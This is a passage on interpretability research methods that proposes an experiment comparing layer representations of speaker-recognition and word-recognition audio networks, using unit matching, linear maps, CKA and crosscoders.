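A researcher can also work out what each layer does in its own network, then compare the findings. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a useful standard for this. They count a pattern of activity as a representation of something if we can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

For example, the fourth layer of a speaker network represents pitch by this standard if pitch can be read from its responses and altering the pitch pattern moves the output towards speakers with higher or lower voices. If the same is true of the fourth layer in a second speaker network, both layers use pitch to identify people, even if no filter in one resembles any filter in the other.

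This avoids the problem of matching units, but researchers can test only the features they think of or find with some method. Methods based on the largest sources of variation tend to reveal easy features first. Gerasimov and colleagues' study of GPT-2 is encouraging because the most repeatable features also had the largest effects, but a stable dictionary could still lack a weak feature that matters.

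### A better version of the audio experiment

The original experiment had one network per dataset, different recordings for each, and no shared probe inputs. A better version would keep the recordings the same and change only the labels. This is practical, since Stephenson et al. and Tuckute et al. have already trained networks to recognise either words or speakers.

1. Choose clips that each have a speaker label and a word label, with about the same number of speakers and words.
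2. Train ten speaker networks and ten word networks on these clips, using Knagg's design and different initial weights. Keep ten untrained networks as well. This gives 45 speaker pairs, 45 word pairs, 45 untrained pairs and 100 cross-task pairs.
3. Record a probe set in which 40 speakers each say the same 40 words on two microphones. Use some speakers from the training set and some new ones, but no clips from the training set.
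4. Compare each layer with the layer of the same number, using individual recordings. Measure the unit match, the linear match in both directions and debiased CKA.
5. Fit every map or pairing on 32 speakers saying 32 of the words, and score it on the other 8 speakers saying the other 8 words. Repeat with different divisions.

The networks should also reach similar accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues' word network made far more errors than their speaker network, so the word task may need fewer words, or words that are easier to tell apart. The 100 cross-task pairs are not independent, because each network appears in many of them, so the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling networks rather than pairs.

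Before comparing networks, the researcher should test the original search for preferred sounds by running it twice on one network. If the two sounds found for each layer 4 filter pair with each other, the layer 4 results would help distinguish five explanations.

| Explanation for the missing pairs | Same-task pairs | Cross-task unit match | Cross-task linear match | Cross-task CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
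| The original method missed real partners | High on all three | High | High | High |
| Different initial weights lead to different features | Low on all three | Equally low | Equally low | Equally low |
| Networks spread the same features over their filters differently | Low unit match, otherwise high | Low | High | High |
| Training weakens what the labels don't need | High on all three | High | High | Low |
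| Training removes or tangles what the labels don't need | High on all three | Low | Low | Low |

"High" here means well above the untrained pairs. Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose same-task pairs have a unit match of 0.50, a linear match of 0.90 and a CKA of 0.70, and cross-task pairs score 0.45, 0.85 and 0.30. The low unit match for same-task pairs would show that changing the initial weights alone changes how features are spread over the filters. CKA is much lower for cross-task pairs than for same-task pairs, while the linear match is only slightly lower, which would show that the labels mainly change how strongly the layer responds to each distinction.

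One strong feature, such as loudness, could still dominate the CKA scores. The researcher could give all the clips the same loudness, then recompute the scores after removing the part of the activations that simple acoustic measurements can predict. If the early layers match only because both respond to the overall balance of frequencies, their score should fall sharply.

The researcher should also test, as Stephenson and colleagues did, whether speakers are harder to separate in the word networks than in untrained ones. If they aren't, the fourth explanation would need other support, such as evidence that the word networks respond much less to differences between speakers than the speaker networks do.

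This design tests the effect of labels, but both of Afonja and colleagues' networks identified speakers. A third group of ten networks, trained to identify different people recorded in the same way, would address their case more directly. If these networks matched the first group of speaker networks as well as those networks matched one another, a change of speakers wouldn't explain the missing pairs. The difference between audiobooks and interviews and the VoxCeleb network's low accuracy would then be more likely causes.

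Finally, the researcher could train BatchTopK crosscoders on several pairs of speaker and word networks, repeating each training run with different initial weights. A feature would count as specific to the speaker task only if it recurred across runs and speaker networks, and if Minder and colleagues' ratio showed little trace of it in the word networks. Removing it should make a speaker network less accurate and leave a word network almost unchanged.

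Comparing recordings from the two microphones can show what such a feature detects. If the feature responds differently to the same person on different microphones, but similarly to different people on the same microphone, the network is using it to recognise recording equipment rather than voices.
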